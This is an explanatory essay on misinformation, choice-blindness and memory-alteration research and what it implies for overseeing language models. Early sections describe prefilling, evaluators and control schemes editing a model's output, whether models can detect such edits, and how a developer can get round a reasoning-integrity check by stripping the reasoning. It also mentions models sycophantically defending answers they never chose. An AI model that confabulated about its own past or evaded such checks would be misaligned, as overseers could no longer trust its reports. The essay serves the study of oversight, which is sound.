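# What eyewitness misinformation and choice blindness research implies for language model oversight

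## Background: false claims about one's own past, and where oversight meets them

People sometimes come to believe false things about what they saw, said or chose because someone else told them so. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s, at first mostly in eyewitnesses and later also in people explaining their own decisions. A similar question now arises about how large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond when someone gives them a false account of their own earlier output. Both the human and the model versions of the problem matter for oversight, which means rating, checking and questioning AI systems to find and correct errors and misconduct.

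- A witness watches a slideshow in which a small red car passes a stop sign and hits a pedestrian. Afterwards an experimenter asks how fast the car was going "when it passed the yield sign". Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues ran this experiment in 1978, and Noba's *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases*, a chapter for psychology students, retells it.
- A shopper at a supermarket tasting stall tries two jams and picks the better one. The experimenters ask for a second taste of the winner and an explanation of the choice, but they have secretly switched the contents of the containers, so the shopper is now tasting the jam they rejected. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, describe how they ran such a stall.
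- A model compares two answers and writes that Response B is better. The next message reads "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asks what makes Response A the stronger one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, prints this exchange with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model.
- Suppose, lastly, that a reviewer sits through a meeting at which the team agrees to postpone a launch. The next morning an AI-written summary arrives for approval, and according to the summary the team agreed to go ahead.

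### How the false claim arrives

Each of these cases involves a fact about the past, someone or something well placed to know it, and a later message that contains a false version of it. The cases differ in how the false version arrives, which determines what the person or model receiving it could check it against.

The simplest route is assertion, in which someone states or presupposes a falsehood about an event without mentioning what the listener did. The yield-sign question, for example, is about speed but presupposes the sign. Psychologists call the resulting error the misinformation effect, meaning that people are less accurate about an event after later exposure to misleading information. The speaker need not intend harm. Witnesses who talk to each other while waiting for the police can pass on honest mistakes, and summarising software can also pass on errors.

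Misattribution is telling a person or a model that they said or chose something they did not, such as saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that did not prefer it. Researchers at the jam stall did this implicitly, by handing shoppers a sample they had not chosen as if it were their choice. They were studying choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option presented as their choice is not the one they chose, and often give reasons for choosing it. Psychologists have also misattributed whole experiences. In the false-feedback studies that Noba describes, researchers told people that a powerful computer system had analysed their questionnaires and concluded, for example, that a certain food had once made them sick.

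Misattribution and disagreement are easy to confuse when studying models. A user who writes "you chose B, but A is obviously better" reports the model's choice correctly but disagrees with it. If the model gives way, that is sycophancy, the tendency to give up a position because the user disagrees. Accepting a false claim that it chose A can look identical from outside, because in both cases the model ends up defending A. Wu therefore tested misattribution and disagreement as separate conditions, alongside a control in which the experimenter used the same calm wording but named the right answer.

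The last way to introduce a false claim about someone's own past is to change the record. For example, an investigator might edit a witness's statement and hand it back, or a developer might rewrite a line in one of a model's earlier messages. In people, this can lead to memory blindness, in which a person fails to notice that someone has altered their earlier statement and later remembers the altered version.

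An assertion or a misattribution leaves the original record, if there was one, intact, so anyone who checks it can refute the claim. After an alteration, the record itself contains the false version, and the only evidence left is indirect, such as a phrase one would not use or an opinion one does not hold. One route can also lead to another. The meeting summary begins as an assertion, but it becomes the record if the team files it as the official minutes and deletes the recording.

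### How a chat model comes to have a past

Unlike a person, a chat model in the basic set-up keeps no memories, even from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same default for Claude. The application around the model therefore sends the full text of the conversation, called the transcript, with every new message. Both companies can also store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still has to read the history to know what was said.

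Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, sets out what happens to a transcript before the model reads it:

1. The application holds a list of messages, each with a role (usually user, assistant or system) and some content. "Assistant" means the model.
2. A template turns the list into one long sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. It adds special tokens that show who is speaking. These markers are the role labels.
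3. At the end the template usually adds one more label, which opens the assistant's turn.
4. The model continues the sequence from there. Without that last label it may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

The formats vary. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One has separate labels for the user and the assistant. The other marks only the start and end of each user message, so the assistant's words are whatever lies outside those markers.

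*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the transcript as a word-for-word store of every turn, which the model rereads at every step. All entries have the same form, and only the role label separates the model's own from the rest. In psychology, source monitoring means working out where a piece of information came from, and reality monitoring is the specific case of telling what one produced from what one received. Li and colleagues look for a counterpart inside the model, a source mark, which is a difference in internal activity between text in the model's own role and the same text in another role.

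The reliability of a role label depends on who sets it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines an assistant message as one sampled from the language model. But it also explains that the application, never the model, sets the role, and that developers may send assistant messages the assistant did not generate. In a harmless example from OpenAI's guide to conversation state, a developer types the start of a knock-knock joke, including the assistant's "Who's there?", and asks for the next line. The model then reads a line labeled as its own that it did not write.

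A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. Anthropic reserves the word for text at the end of the transcript, which Claude then continues. Its models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject requests that end with such text, though developers can still write earlier assistant turns by hand. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover the answer, earlier turns and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. This broader sense is more useful for questions about a model's past.

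In their worked example, a model consistently prefers indie games to blockbusters. An experimenter can write reasoning that leans towards blockbusters and break it off mid-sentence for the model to continue. The experimenter can also write roughly the first 25 words of an answer praising blockbusters, or invent a complete earlier turn in which the assistant chose blockbusters and then have the user ask for one final answer.

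Evaluators have good reasons to present a model with words it didn't write as if they were its own. A safety test may start from a transcript in which the assistant has already begun misconduct, to see whether the model continues it. Some schemes for controlling an untrusted model also edit or replace its output as it works. Both methods are less useful if the model can tell that the words are not its own, so Wang and colleagues studied whether it can.

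Anthropic has recently made it harder to alter the part of a conversation that comes before a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company now checks on several recent models that a block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that preceded it, and returns an error if they differ. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's programming interface, and on four other models to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. It is meant to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and protects the accuracy of the transcript only as a side effect. A developer can still send an edited history by removing the reasoning, because the check then has nothing to compare.

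Even an accurate transcript may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that recent Claude models keep the reasoning from their earlier turns by default, while the system strips it out for older ones. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a similar change. The GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but models released before them do not unless a developer arranges otherwise. So if someone asks an older model why it chose B two turns ago, the model has only the visible text to go on, not the reasoning it wrote while deciding. With OpenAI's models, the person asking cannot look up that reasoning either, because OpenAI does not return the raw text.

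Long conversations lose material in other ways. ChatGPT cuts conversations that are too long for the model, and OpenAI warns that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Anthropic offers compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. A model that continues from such a summary is roughly like the reviewer with the meeting notes, except that it has no memory of the original turns to check the summary against.

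Some models also work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as file access or web search. Li and colleagues note that agents read and write their own records. A saved note can outlast the conversation in which it was written. When the agent later opens the file with a tool, the text is labeled as tool output, even though the model may have written all of it. Anyone with access to the file could also have changed it in the meantime.

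### Three oversight jobs

Rating answers for training is the job furthest from the user's view. A rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The record of that pick is a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a model that scores answers, and its scores then steer the training of the chat model or select among its outputs. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

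P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula allows for noise: two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and as the gap widens, the choice of the higher-scoring answer approaches certainty. Wu argues that common practice makes a stronger assumption, that a preference would stay the same with another annotator or under another framing, so one label per pair is enough. If raters can mistake the rejected answer for their own choice and justify it, that assumption is doubtful. Developers also use language models as raters, and the exchange with DeepSeek-V3 tested a model in that role.

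Reviewers of AI-written work check summaries, reports, code and anything else a person must approve before others rely on it. They often check it against their own memory. Someone reviewing a meeting summary compares it with what they remember, but they have to read it first. If reading the summary changes their memory to match it, they will find no discrepancy, and their approval will be worth little. A recording, or notes the reviewer made before the summary arrived, would give them a standard that the summary cannot affect.

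People also ask models what they did and why, as when a user gets a puzzling answer or an investigator finds that an agent has deleted the wrong files. Both the question and the answer can contain false claims. The question may rest on a false premise, as the yield-sign question did, or blame the model for something that appears nowhere in its transcript. The answer may be a confabulation, which in people means a sincere but false account of one's own past or reasons. Applied to models, the word describes only the output and implies nothing about sincerity.

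The question "did you write this?" can mean two things. Li and colleagues test whether a model recognises the source that the conversation assigns, so any text under the assistant label counts as the model's own. Wang and colleagues test whether a model can tell text it produced from text that somebody inserted. For prefilled text, the correct answer is "yes" in the first sense and "no" in the second, so an investigator who gets a "yes" has to know which question the model answered. Sometimes the investigator can check a record instead of asking the model. OpenAI, for example, keeps each response for 30 days by default, and a developer can compare that copy with the transcript.

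## Experiments on eyewitness memory

Psychologists who study the misinformation effect create the event that participants witness, because outside the laboratory there is rarely a recording to check a witness's memory against. Their usual experiment has three stages. Participants first watch an event, such as a filmed accident. They then read an account of it or answer questions about it, and some of them receive material that contains a falsehood. Finally, everyone takes a test on the original event, and the experimenters compare the misled participants with those who received correct or neutral information.

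### Two studies of car accidents

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Each of five groups of nine students read a different verb: "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimates ranged from 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed into". The true speed had much less effect on the estimates. Students guessed an average of 37.7 for a staged crash at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40.

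A verb can change someone's speed estimate without changing their memory, since a person unsure whether a car was going 30 or 40 mph may choose the number that fits the verb. To test whether memory also changed, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 other students a film of a four-second crash. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film had shown none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. Part of the difference came from the higher speed estimates, because a faster crash makes broken glass more likely. But among students who gave similar estimates, "smashed" still raised the rate of false "yes"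 answers by about 12 percentage points on average.

Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they hear afterwards merge into one memory, and that people can no longer tell what they saw from what they heard. The glass result fits this idea, but some students may instead have remembered the word "smashed" and reasoned that a smash breaks glass.

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) describes an experiment on memory for a traffic sign. In the main version, 195 students watched 30 slides for about three seconds each. Half saw a red Datsun at a stop sign and half saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions. In question 17, some students were asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the stop sign, and the others were asked the same question about the yield sign. After spending 20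 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair they thought they had seen. When the question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one.

The gap of 34 points overstates the harm, because the better group had received a correct reminder. In another of their experiments, with new slides, the comparison group read nothing about the critical details and scored 70.8%, while the group given misinformation scored 55.3%. Students who had forgotten the sign would guess correctly half the time, so the score of 41% in the first experiment suggests that some students chose the wrong sign because it had been suggested to them.

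Psychologists have since run hundreds of such experiments. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts the average effect at g = 0.735. Here, g is the difference between the average scores of the misled and comparison groups, divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person does worse than about 77% of the comparison group. The effect varies enormously between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.83, which is larger than the average effect. Some set-ups therefore produce a very large error and others little or none. This is one reason the meta-analysis treats the misinformation effect as a cluster of related phenomena, with causes partly in memory and partly in how people decide what to answer.

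### Overwriting, gap-filling and going along

A student who was shown a stop sign may later pick the yield sign for any of three reasons. The question may have damaged the memory of the stop sign, which Loftus's early work described as overwriting. This is the only one of the three in which the student loses something they knew. The student may instead never have noticed the stop sign and filled the gap from the question, or may remember it but go along with the questionnaire, out of trust or to please the experimenter.

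In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test cannot distinguish damaged memory from belief in the text or failure to notice the original detail, and they designed a modified test that could. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) describes the method. Participants saw slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair with, for example, a hammer. Misled participants then read about a screwdriver, while the others read only about a "tool". The standard test offers hammer and screwdriver as options. McCloskey and Zaragoza instead offered hammer and wrench, and no participant had seen or read about a wrench. People who remember the hammer can pick it even if they believe the text, and people who never noticed the tool have to guess in either group, so only damage to the memory of the hammer should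 lower the misled group's score.

A misled group can score lower than a control group even if the misinformation makes nobody forget what they saw. Suppose each group has 100 people, 40 of whom remember the hammer. In the control group, the other 60 guess and 30 are right, for a score of 70. In the misled group, 30 of the other 60 remember reading "screwdriver" and choose it. The remaining 30 guess and 15 are right, for a score of 55. The misled group scores 15 points lower because 30 people chose the screwdriver instead of guessing, and half of them would have guessed correctly.

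The table adds two variations. In one, ten of the 40 who remember the hammer also defer to the text. In the other, the text replaces the hammer with the screwdriver in those ten people's memories.

| | Hammer or screwdriver (standard) | Hammer or wrench (modified) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 70 | 70 |
| Misled: gaps filled | 55 | 70 |
| Misled: gaps filled, ten go along | 45 | 70 |
| Misled: gaps filled, ten memories overwritten | 45 | 65 |

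The standard test gives the same score whether people go along with the misinformation or have their memory overwritten by it. The modified test separates the two, but weakly. If ten people lose the original memory, the score drops by only five points, because half of them guess right.

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with the modified test, found no significant difference between misled and control items, and concluded that there was no evidence of damage to memory. Payne and colleagues later pooled 44 comparisons from the literature. Only 14 had been significant individually, but together they showed a small, reliable drop, from 75.8% correct for control items to 71.7% for misled ones. By the arithmetic of the example, about 52 people in 100 remember the detail without misinformation, and about 43 remember it with misinformation. Misinformation would then make roughly one in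 six of those who would otherwise have remembered the detail forget it. Payne and colleagues also note that researchers may have left contrary results unpublished, in which case the true loss is smaller. Misinformation therefore seems to do some damage to memory, but this damage accounts for only part of the error on the standard test.

Some of the remaining errors may come from students going along with the experimenter's suggestion, a possibility Loftus and colleagues considered in 1978. After one of their tests, they told students that the questionnaire might have assumed a certain sign was there, and asked them to write down both the sign they had seen and the sign the questionnaire had mentioned. Students who had only been going along could now report the correct sign. Of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong sign, only two (12%) answered both parts correctly. The group is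 small, and although the result is evidence against going along, it doesn't show that the students had ever noticed the stop sign, since those who missed it could not have reported it either. In a separate check, students filled in a diagram of the scene straight after the slides. When the diagram showed a car near the intersection, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign drew the right one. Over half had clearly noticed the sign, but many of the others may have had a gap in memory that misinformation could fill.

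More recently, in *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, replicated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a car accident made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. They then repeated it with four answer options instead of two and had people bet points according to their confidence, which gave participants a reason to report what they actually remembered. The effect shrank but did not vanish, so some but not all of the error on the ordinary test comes from participants going along with the false statements.

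Wiechert and colleagues also reversed the order, putting the misleading version before the event, and the effect disappeared. They take this to favour theories in which the later version replaces or blocks the earlier one over theories in which people report whichever version is more active in memory. They are cautious about this interpretation because the change of order may itself have produced the result.

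*Eyewitness Recall and Testimony*, a review chapter by Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith, describes experiments in which the misinformation effect wore off with time or shrank when people had better cues for remembering. Both findings suggest that the original memory is often still stored but harder to retrieve. Misinformation is more likely to impair memory when the false detail closely resembles the true one. In one study, reading about a gold ring impaired memory for a silver ring, but reading about a gold earring did not.

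Pansky and colleagues distinguish the quantity of memory from its accuracy. A witness who recalls 10 of the 20 details of a scene and adds 2 false ones has a quantity of 50% (10 of 20) and an accuracy of 83% (10 of 12). Forced choices can't measure the two separately, because a person who picks the wrong slide has automatically failed to pick the right one. In almost every study that uses tests where the two can vary separately, misled people report more false details. They recall fewer true details only under certain conditions.

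### Mistaking where a memory came from

People can report a suggested detail in good faith while their memory of what they saw remains intact. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay explained how in *Source Monitoring* (1993), the standard account of how people work out where a memory came from. In their account, memories do not come with reliable source labels. A person has to infer the source each time a detail comes to mind, whereas a chat transcript labels each message by role.

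People first infer where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of things a person has seen tend to include colour, shape and sound, along with a place, a time and perhaps a feeling. Memories of things a person has imagined or worked out usually have less of this detail and more trace of mental effort. Most of the time people judge quickly, concluding that they must have seen something because the memory is vivid and has a location. They can also check more slowly by looking for related memories and asking whether the supposed source makes sense, for example whether they could have seen a sign from where they were standing.

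How strictly people check a memory depends on what they want it for. They tend to skip the slow check when they are hurried or distracted, when little is at stake, or when the question asks only whether something is familiar. The quick comparison goes wrong when two sources resemble each other, and also when a person pictures a suggested detail while reading about it. The memory of a sign they only read about then includes a colour and a shape. Stop signs all look alike, so an imagined one will match the one on the slide, but shovels vary. Loftus and colleagues thought this might be why their participants resisted a false shovel more often than a false sign.

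Lindsay and Johnson tested the idea in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989). Participants looked at a picture and then read a description that mentioned objects the picture did not contain. Some took an ordinary yes/no test of what had been in the picture, and misled participants made the usual error of saying yes to objects they had only read about. Others had to say whether they remembered each object from the picture, the text, both or neither, and this reduced the error. Many misled participants therefore still had information about the source but did not use it when they only had to answer yes or no. The result is largely about what people report, and it shows that the wording of a test can create some of the error the test is supposed to measure.

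In other cases people supply convincing detail for something that never existed. Loftus and Banaji's *Memory Modification and the Role of the Media* describes a classroom project at a train station. A student pretended to steal something from a bag, and the bag's owner cried out to bystanders that her tape recorder was missing. A week later, another student telephoned the bystanders, posing as an insurance agent. About half said they had seen the nonexistent tape recorder. Some described it as black, others as grey, and a few said it was in a case. There was no comparison group, so the proportion means little, but descriptions like these would easily pass a quick check for vividness.

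The same process can produce false memories of whole events. In an experiment that Noba describes, researchers gave students four stories from their childhood, supposedly all from relatives, including an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. After three rounds of questions, a quarter of the students believed it had happened. Pansky and colleagues propose that a person first accepts that the event is plausible, then builds an image or story around it from things they know about themselves, and finally mistakes that image for a memory.

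### What makes people more or less susceptible

The timing of misinformation matters a good deal. In the largest of the 1978 experiments, with 648 students, some answered the misleading questionnaire right after the slides and others just before the test, which came anywhere from 20 minutes to a week later. Misled students were right 46% of the time when the questionnaire came early and 31.5% when it came late. Loftus and colleagues concluded that a weaker memory is easier to alter. But students who had read nothing about the sign did no better than chance after two days, so most of them had no memory of it to alter. At the longer delays, most of the error must have come from students filling a gap in memory with the questionnaire's detail or simply going along with it. The distinction matters little for a reviewer who reads a summary several days after a meeting, since the summary provides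 the answer either way.

The delay result does not hold in every study. Loftus and colleagues mention a 1977 study by Dooling and Christiaansen, on memory for a text about a famous person, in which misinformation did more harm when it came before the delay. They acknowledge that neither team could explain the difference.

The fifty-year meta-analysis finds larger misinformation effects in experiments where the comparison group remembered the event better, as Payne and colleagues had found on the modified test. If the comparison group is guessing, there is no memory for misinformation to damage, so the larger effects don't mean that a good memory makes people gullible. According to Pansky and colleagues, once memory is above chance, misinformation does more damage to weaker memories.

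People resist misinformation better when they notice, as they read, that it conflicts with what they saw. Loftus and Banaji call this discrepancy detection. They report a study by Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) in which participants saw slides of a purse snatching and then read an account of it on a screen, one sentence at a time. The account given to the misled participants changed a tavern sign to a restaurant sign and a woman's red hair to black. Those who resisted the false details averaged 10.1 seconds per sentence, and the most suggestible averaged 7.6. Slow readers might differ from fast ones in other ways, so in similar experiments the researchers also told some people how fast to read. Those told to read slowly noticed more discrepancies.

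People can still be misled later by errors they noticed at first. Pansky and colleagues cite an experiment in which people correctly rejected false statements about an event but later remembered some of them as true, especially after a long interval.

Psychologists also used to think that falsehoods that flatly contradicted what people saw would not mislead them, because participants in a 1979 study by Loftus resisted a blatant falsehood and seemed to become warier of subtler ones. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated the study as a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data. According to Loftus (2025), in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, the replication found neither the resistance nor the added wariness. Readers may therefore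 miss even large errors.

Loftus and Banaji report that people tend to reject misinformation from a source that looks biased, but they also reject correct information from it. Suspicion is unreliable for another reason. Under the source monitoring framework, people can discount a claim only while they remember who made it, and they tend to forget the source. The fifty-year meta-analysis confirms that warnings given after the misinformation also reduce its effect.

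Fellow witnesses are an especially effective source of misinformation because they were there and have no reason to lie. Noba describes a 2008 experiment in which pairs of people sat in front of one screen wearing differently polarised glasses, so that each unknowingly saw a different version of a film about an electrician who steals from an empty house. The versions differed in eight details. The partners first answered questions together, which made them discuss four of those details, and then each took a longer test alone. They were right about 79% of the differing details they had not discussed and 34% of those they had. Because they took the second test alone, they were not merely avoiding disagreement with a partner. But some may have remembered their own version and decided that their partner had probably seen better, and the scores cannot distinguish that from a changed memory.

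### Feedback on a choice already made

Confidence is not a reliable way to spot these errors. In the large 1978 experiment, students rated their answers from 1 (sure) to 3 (guessing). Overall, they were somewhat surer when they were right (average 1.92) than when they were wrong (2.18). But when they received misinformation shortly before the test, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

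Other people can also change how confident a witness remembers having been. In Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield's *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), 352 participants watched a security video and tried to pick out the gunman from a set of photographs. He was not in the set, and all of them picked someone else. The experimenters then congratulated some on identifying the suspect, told others that the suspect was a different person in the set, and gave the rest no feedback. When later asked about the original experience, those who had been congratulated recalled being more certain when they chose, getting a better view of the gunman and deciding more quickly than those who had received no feedback.

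In the post-identification feedback effect, feedback given after a witness identifies someone changes the witness's account of how they made the identification. The identification itself stays the same, unlike when an investigator alters a witness's statement. At least the witness's report is wrong, since nothing said after the choice could have improved their view of the culprit. Whether their memory is also wrong is harder to establish. Witnesses may have had a definite sense of their certainty and lost it, or they may have worked out an answer only when asked, using the feedback as evidence. In a second experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked some witnesses how certain they were before giving any feedback. The feedback then had less influence, which suggests that many of the other witnesses had been working out an answer after the fact, though the effect remained large on some measures.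 Witnesses who denied that the feedback had swayed them showed as strong an effect as those who admitted it, so asking them did not help identify who had been influenced.

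## Experiments with swapped choices and altered statements

To test whether people are harder to mislead about their own decisions than about a road sign they saw for three seconds, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden secretly swapped what people had chosen. Others later applied the same idea to witnesses, altering their statements and handing them back.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials they used a card trick to hand over the wrong photograph:

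1. The experimenter held up two cards, each with a second card hidden behind it that showed the opposite face.
2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, using a sleeve to cover the card the participant had seen.
4. About two seconds after losing sight of the faces, the participant picked up the card, now showing the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

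Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as detected at the time if the participant showed any sign of noticing, even a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. Afterwards they interviewed every participant, first asking what the person had thought of the experiment and ending with a full description of the trick. Anyone who then said they had noticed something could go through their photographs and pick out the false ones. Correct picks counted as detections in hindsight, or as possible detections if the person also picked out genuine choices by mistake.

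The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and later detections raised the total to no more than 26%. Participants who could look at each pair for as long as they liked detected more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Because one detection makes a person suspicious of later trials, the researchers also recalculated the rates without the trials that followed a first detection, which lowered them. Before revealing the trick, they asked people who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed all three swaps, 84% thought they would.

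People's explanations for choices they had not made were much like those for their real choices. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the two groups. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of those explanations.

Some explanations were certainly confabulated, as when a participant who had picked a blonde praised the other woman's dark hair. Others must have referred to the original choice, as when someone said they liked a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Many, such as "she has a nice face", could describe either woman. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up reasons for their real choices. The similarity between explanations for swapped and real choices is weak evidence for this, because the same vague sentence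 can be a true reason for one choice and an invented reason for another.

### From jam to politics

Strangers' faces are easy to confuse, and the choice between them had no consequences. The Lund group's supermarket stall used more distinctive products. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reports that shoppers still missed more than half the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between teas smelling of mango and Pernod, an aniseed liqueur.

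In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg moved on to moral and political opinions. Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, describes how they asked people to rate their agreement with statements, such as one saying that governments should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale. When the participant turned the page, a sticky patch on the clipboard pulled off some of the statements and exposed reversed versions underneath. The ratings didn't change, so a participant who had agreed with the ban now appeared to support mass monitoring. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said. Changing the statement under a genuine rating is like leaving a language model's answer alone and rewriting the user's message above it, as a developer could.

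People are better at noticing changes to answers about their own misconduct. *(Choice) Blind Justice*, a review for lawyers by Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), describes a study in which researchers asked people how often they had done things like shoplifting. The researchers then changed some answers by two steps on a four-step scale, for example from "never" to "sometimes". People missed about 15% of the changes when they discussed their answers in the same session, and 36% when they did so a week later. The table compares these results with those of a political survey of 118 people that Pärnamets describes.

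| What the experimenters changed | Share that participants noticed or corrected |
|---|---|
| The preferred face | 13% at the time, at most 26% in all |
| The preferred jam or tea | At most a third |
| The statements in a moral and political survey | Under half |
| The answers in a political survey | 58% |
| Answers about one's own misconduct | About 85% in the same session, 64% a week later |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because correcting an answer is easier than realising that someone has changed it. A person who says "I must have ticked the wrong box" has rejected the false answer but still believes they gave it.

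### Noticing without saying so

All these rates depend on what participants tell the experimenter, so a person who notices a swap and keeps quiet counts as blind. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest in 2005 that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to say something odd was going on. But the interviews can only rule this out if participants were more candid in them than during the experiment.

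*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection directly. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer and later explained 16 of their choices, eight of which the program had swapped. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the explanation. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. The researchers then told them about the manipulation and showed them every pair in a new order. Participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped.

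Ten of the 41 participants reported no swaps during the task, yet on average they later identified almost seven of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the false pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who reported only some swaps had at first thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. Grassi and colleagues call noticing a swap without reporting it "covert detection".

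A second experiment with 23 people used black-and-white faces like those in the 2005 study and found much weaker evidence for covert detection. Participants pointed out 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 29% of those they had let pass. The identification test may also overcount covert detection, because someone who noticed nothing at the time could look at a pair, see which picture they like better, remember explaining the other one, and work out that the program had swapped them.

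Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In both experiments the pupils widened more after a swap than after a genuine choice, including when participants didn't report the swap. The researchers take this as a sign that people had noticed. In a 2023 study, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had found a similar response to unreported swaps but attributed it to mental effort without awareness. The pupil data fit both explanations, because the brain might register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. The participants' own remarks are better evidence of whether they noticed. One participant sounded surprised by the first two false pictures and said so, but still gave reasons for choosing them.

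Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), found that people report more swaps when they have less faith in the experimenter. In one experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, and three of each student's choices were swapped. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the first swap, and an actor playing a researcher fixed it either confidently or with obvious difficulty. On the next swap, 44% of those who had watched him struggle pressed the button for "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had seen him fix it confidently and 13% of the group that had no error. By the third swap the groups no longer differed reliably. In two further experiments, one of them online with 442 people, participants also detected the first swap more often when they had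 heard or read something that made the researchers seem less competent.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely they think a swap is and on the consequences they expect from complaining. Suppose a picture looks wrong in a way that is 50 times more likely after a swap than without one. A participant who believes that swaps happen once in 1,000 trials should still put the chance of a swap at only about 5%, and will reasonably blame their own memory. Given the same evidence, a participant who trusts the experimenters less, and thinks they mix up the pictures in one trial in 20, should put it at about 72%. A lower threshold should also produce more false alarms, and in the second and third experiments people who doubted the researchers did report slightly more swaps that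 had not happened.

This account allows for people who notice a swap and keep quiet, and for people who have a vague doubt and dismiss it, but it does not explain everyone who misses a swap. Vogel's thesis at Lund reports that people still missed false feedback when they were told to detect it, although Johansson and colleagues had earlier been sure that most participants would spot the swaps at once if asked to look for them. A general tendency to please others does not seem to be the cause either. Marchant and colleagues report that measures of compliance and social desirability have consistently failed to predict who misses a swap, although Grassi and colleagues describe those results as mixed.

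Some participants whom researchers counted as blind to a swap therefore noticed it and said nothing. This was probably more common in computer tasks with distinctive pictures than in the original card trick. The difference matters less to someone who relies on the record than to a psychologist, because the record is just as wrong when a person notices the wrong answer under their name and explains it anyway as when they notice nothing.

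### What people choose afterwards

If participants were only playing along with a swap, they should return to their original choice when asked again. In a follow-up published in 2014, the Lund group had participants choose between faces, swapped some of the choices as before, and then showed them all the pairs again. Cochran reports that people chose the same face both times in 93% of the pairs without a swap, but in only 57% of the pairs with one. When they had not noticed the swap, they chose the same face 43% of the time, so they switched to the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

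The comparison between 93% and 57% is the more reliable one. People probably miss swaps more often when they had little initial preference, and those choices would be less stable even without a swap. Some participants may also have picked the false face again to stay consistent with the reasons they had just given.

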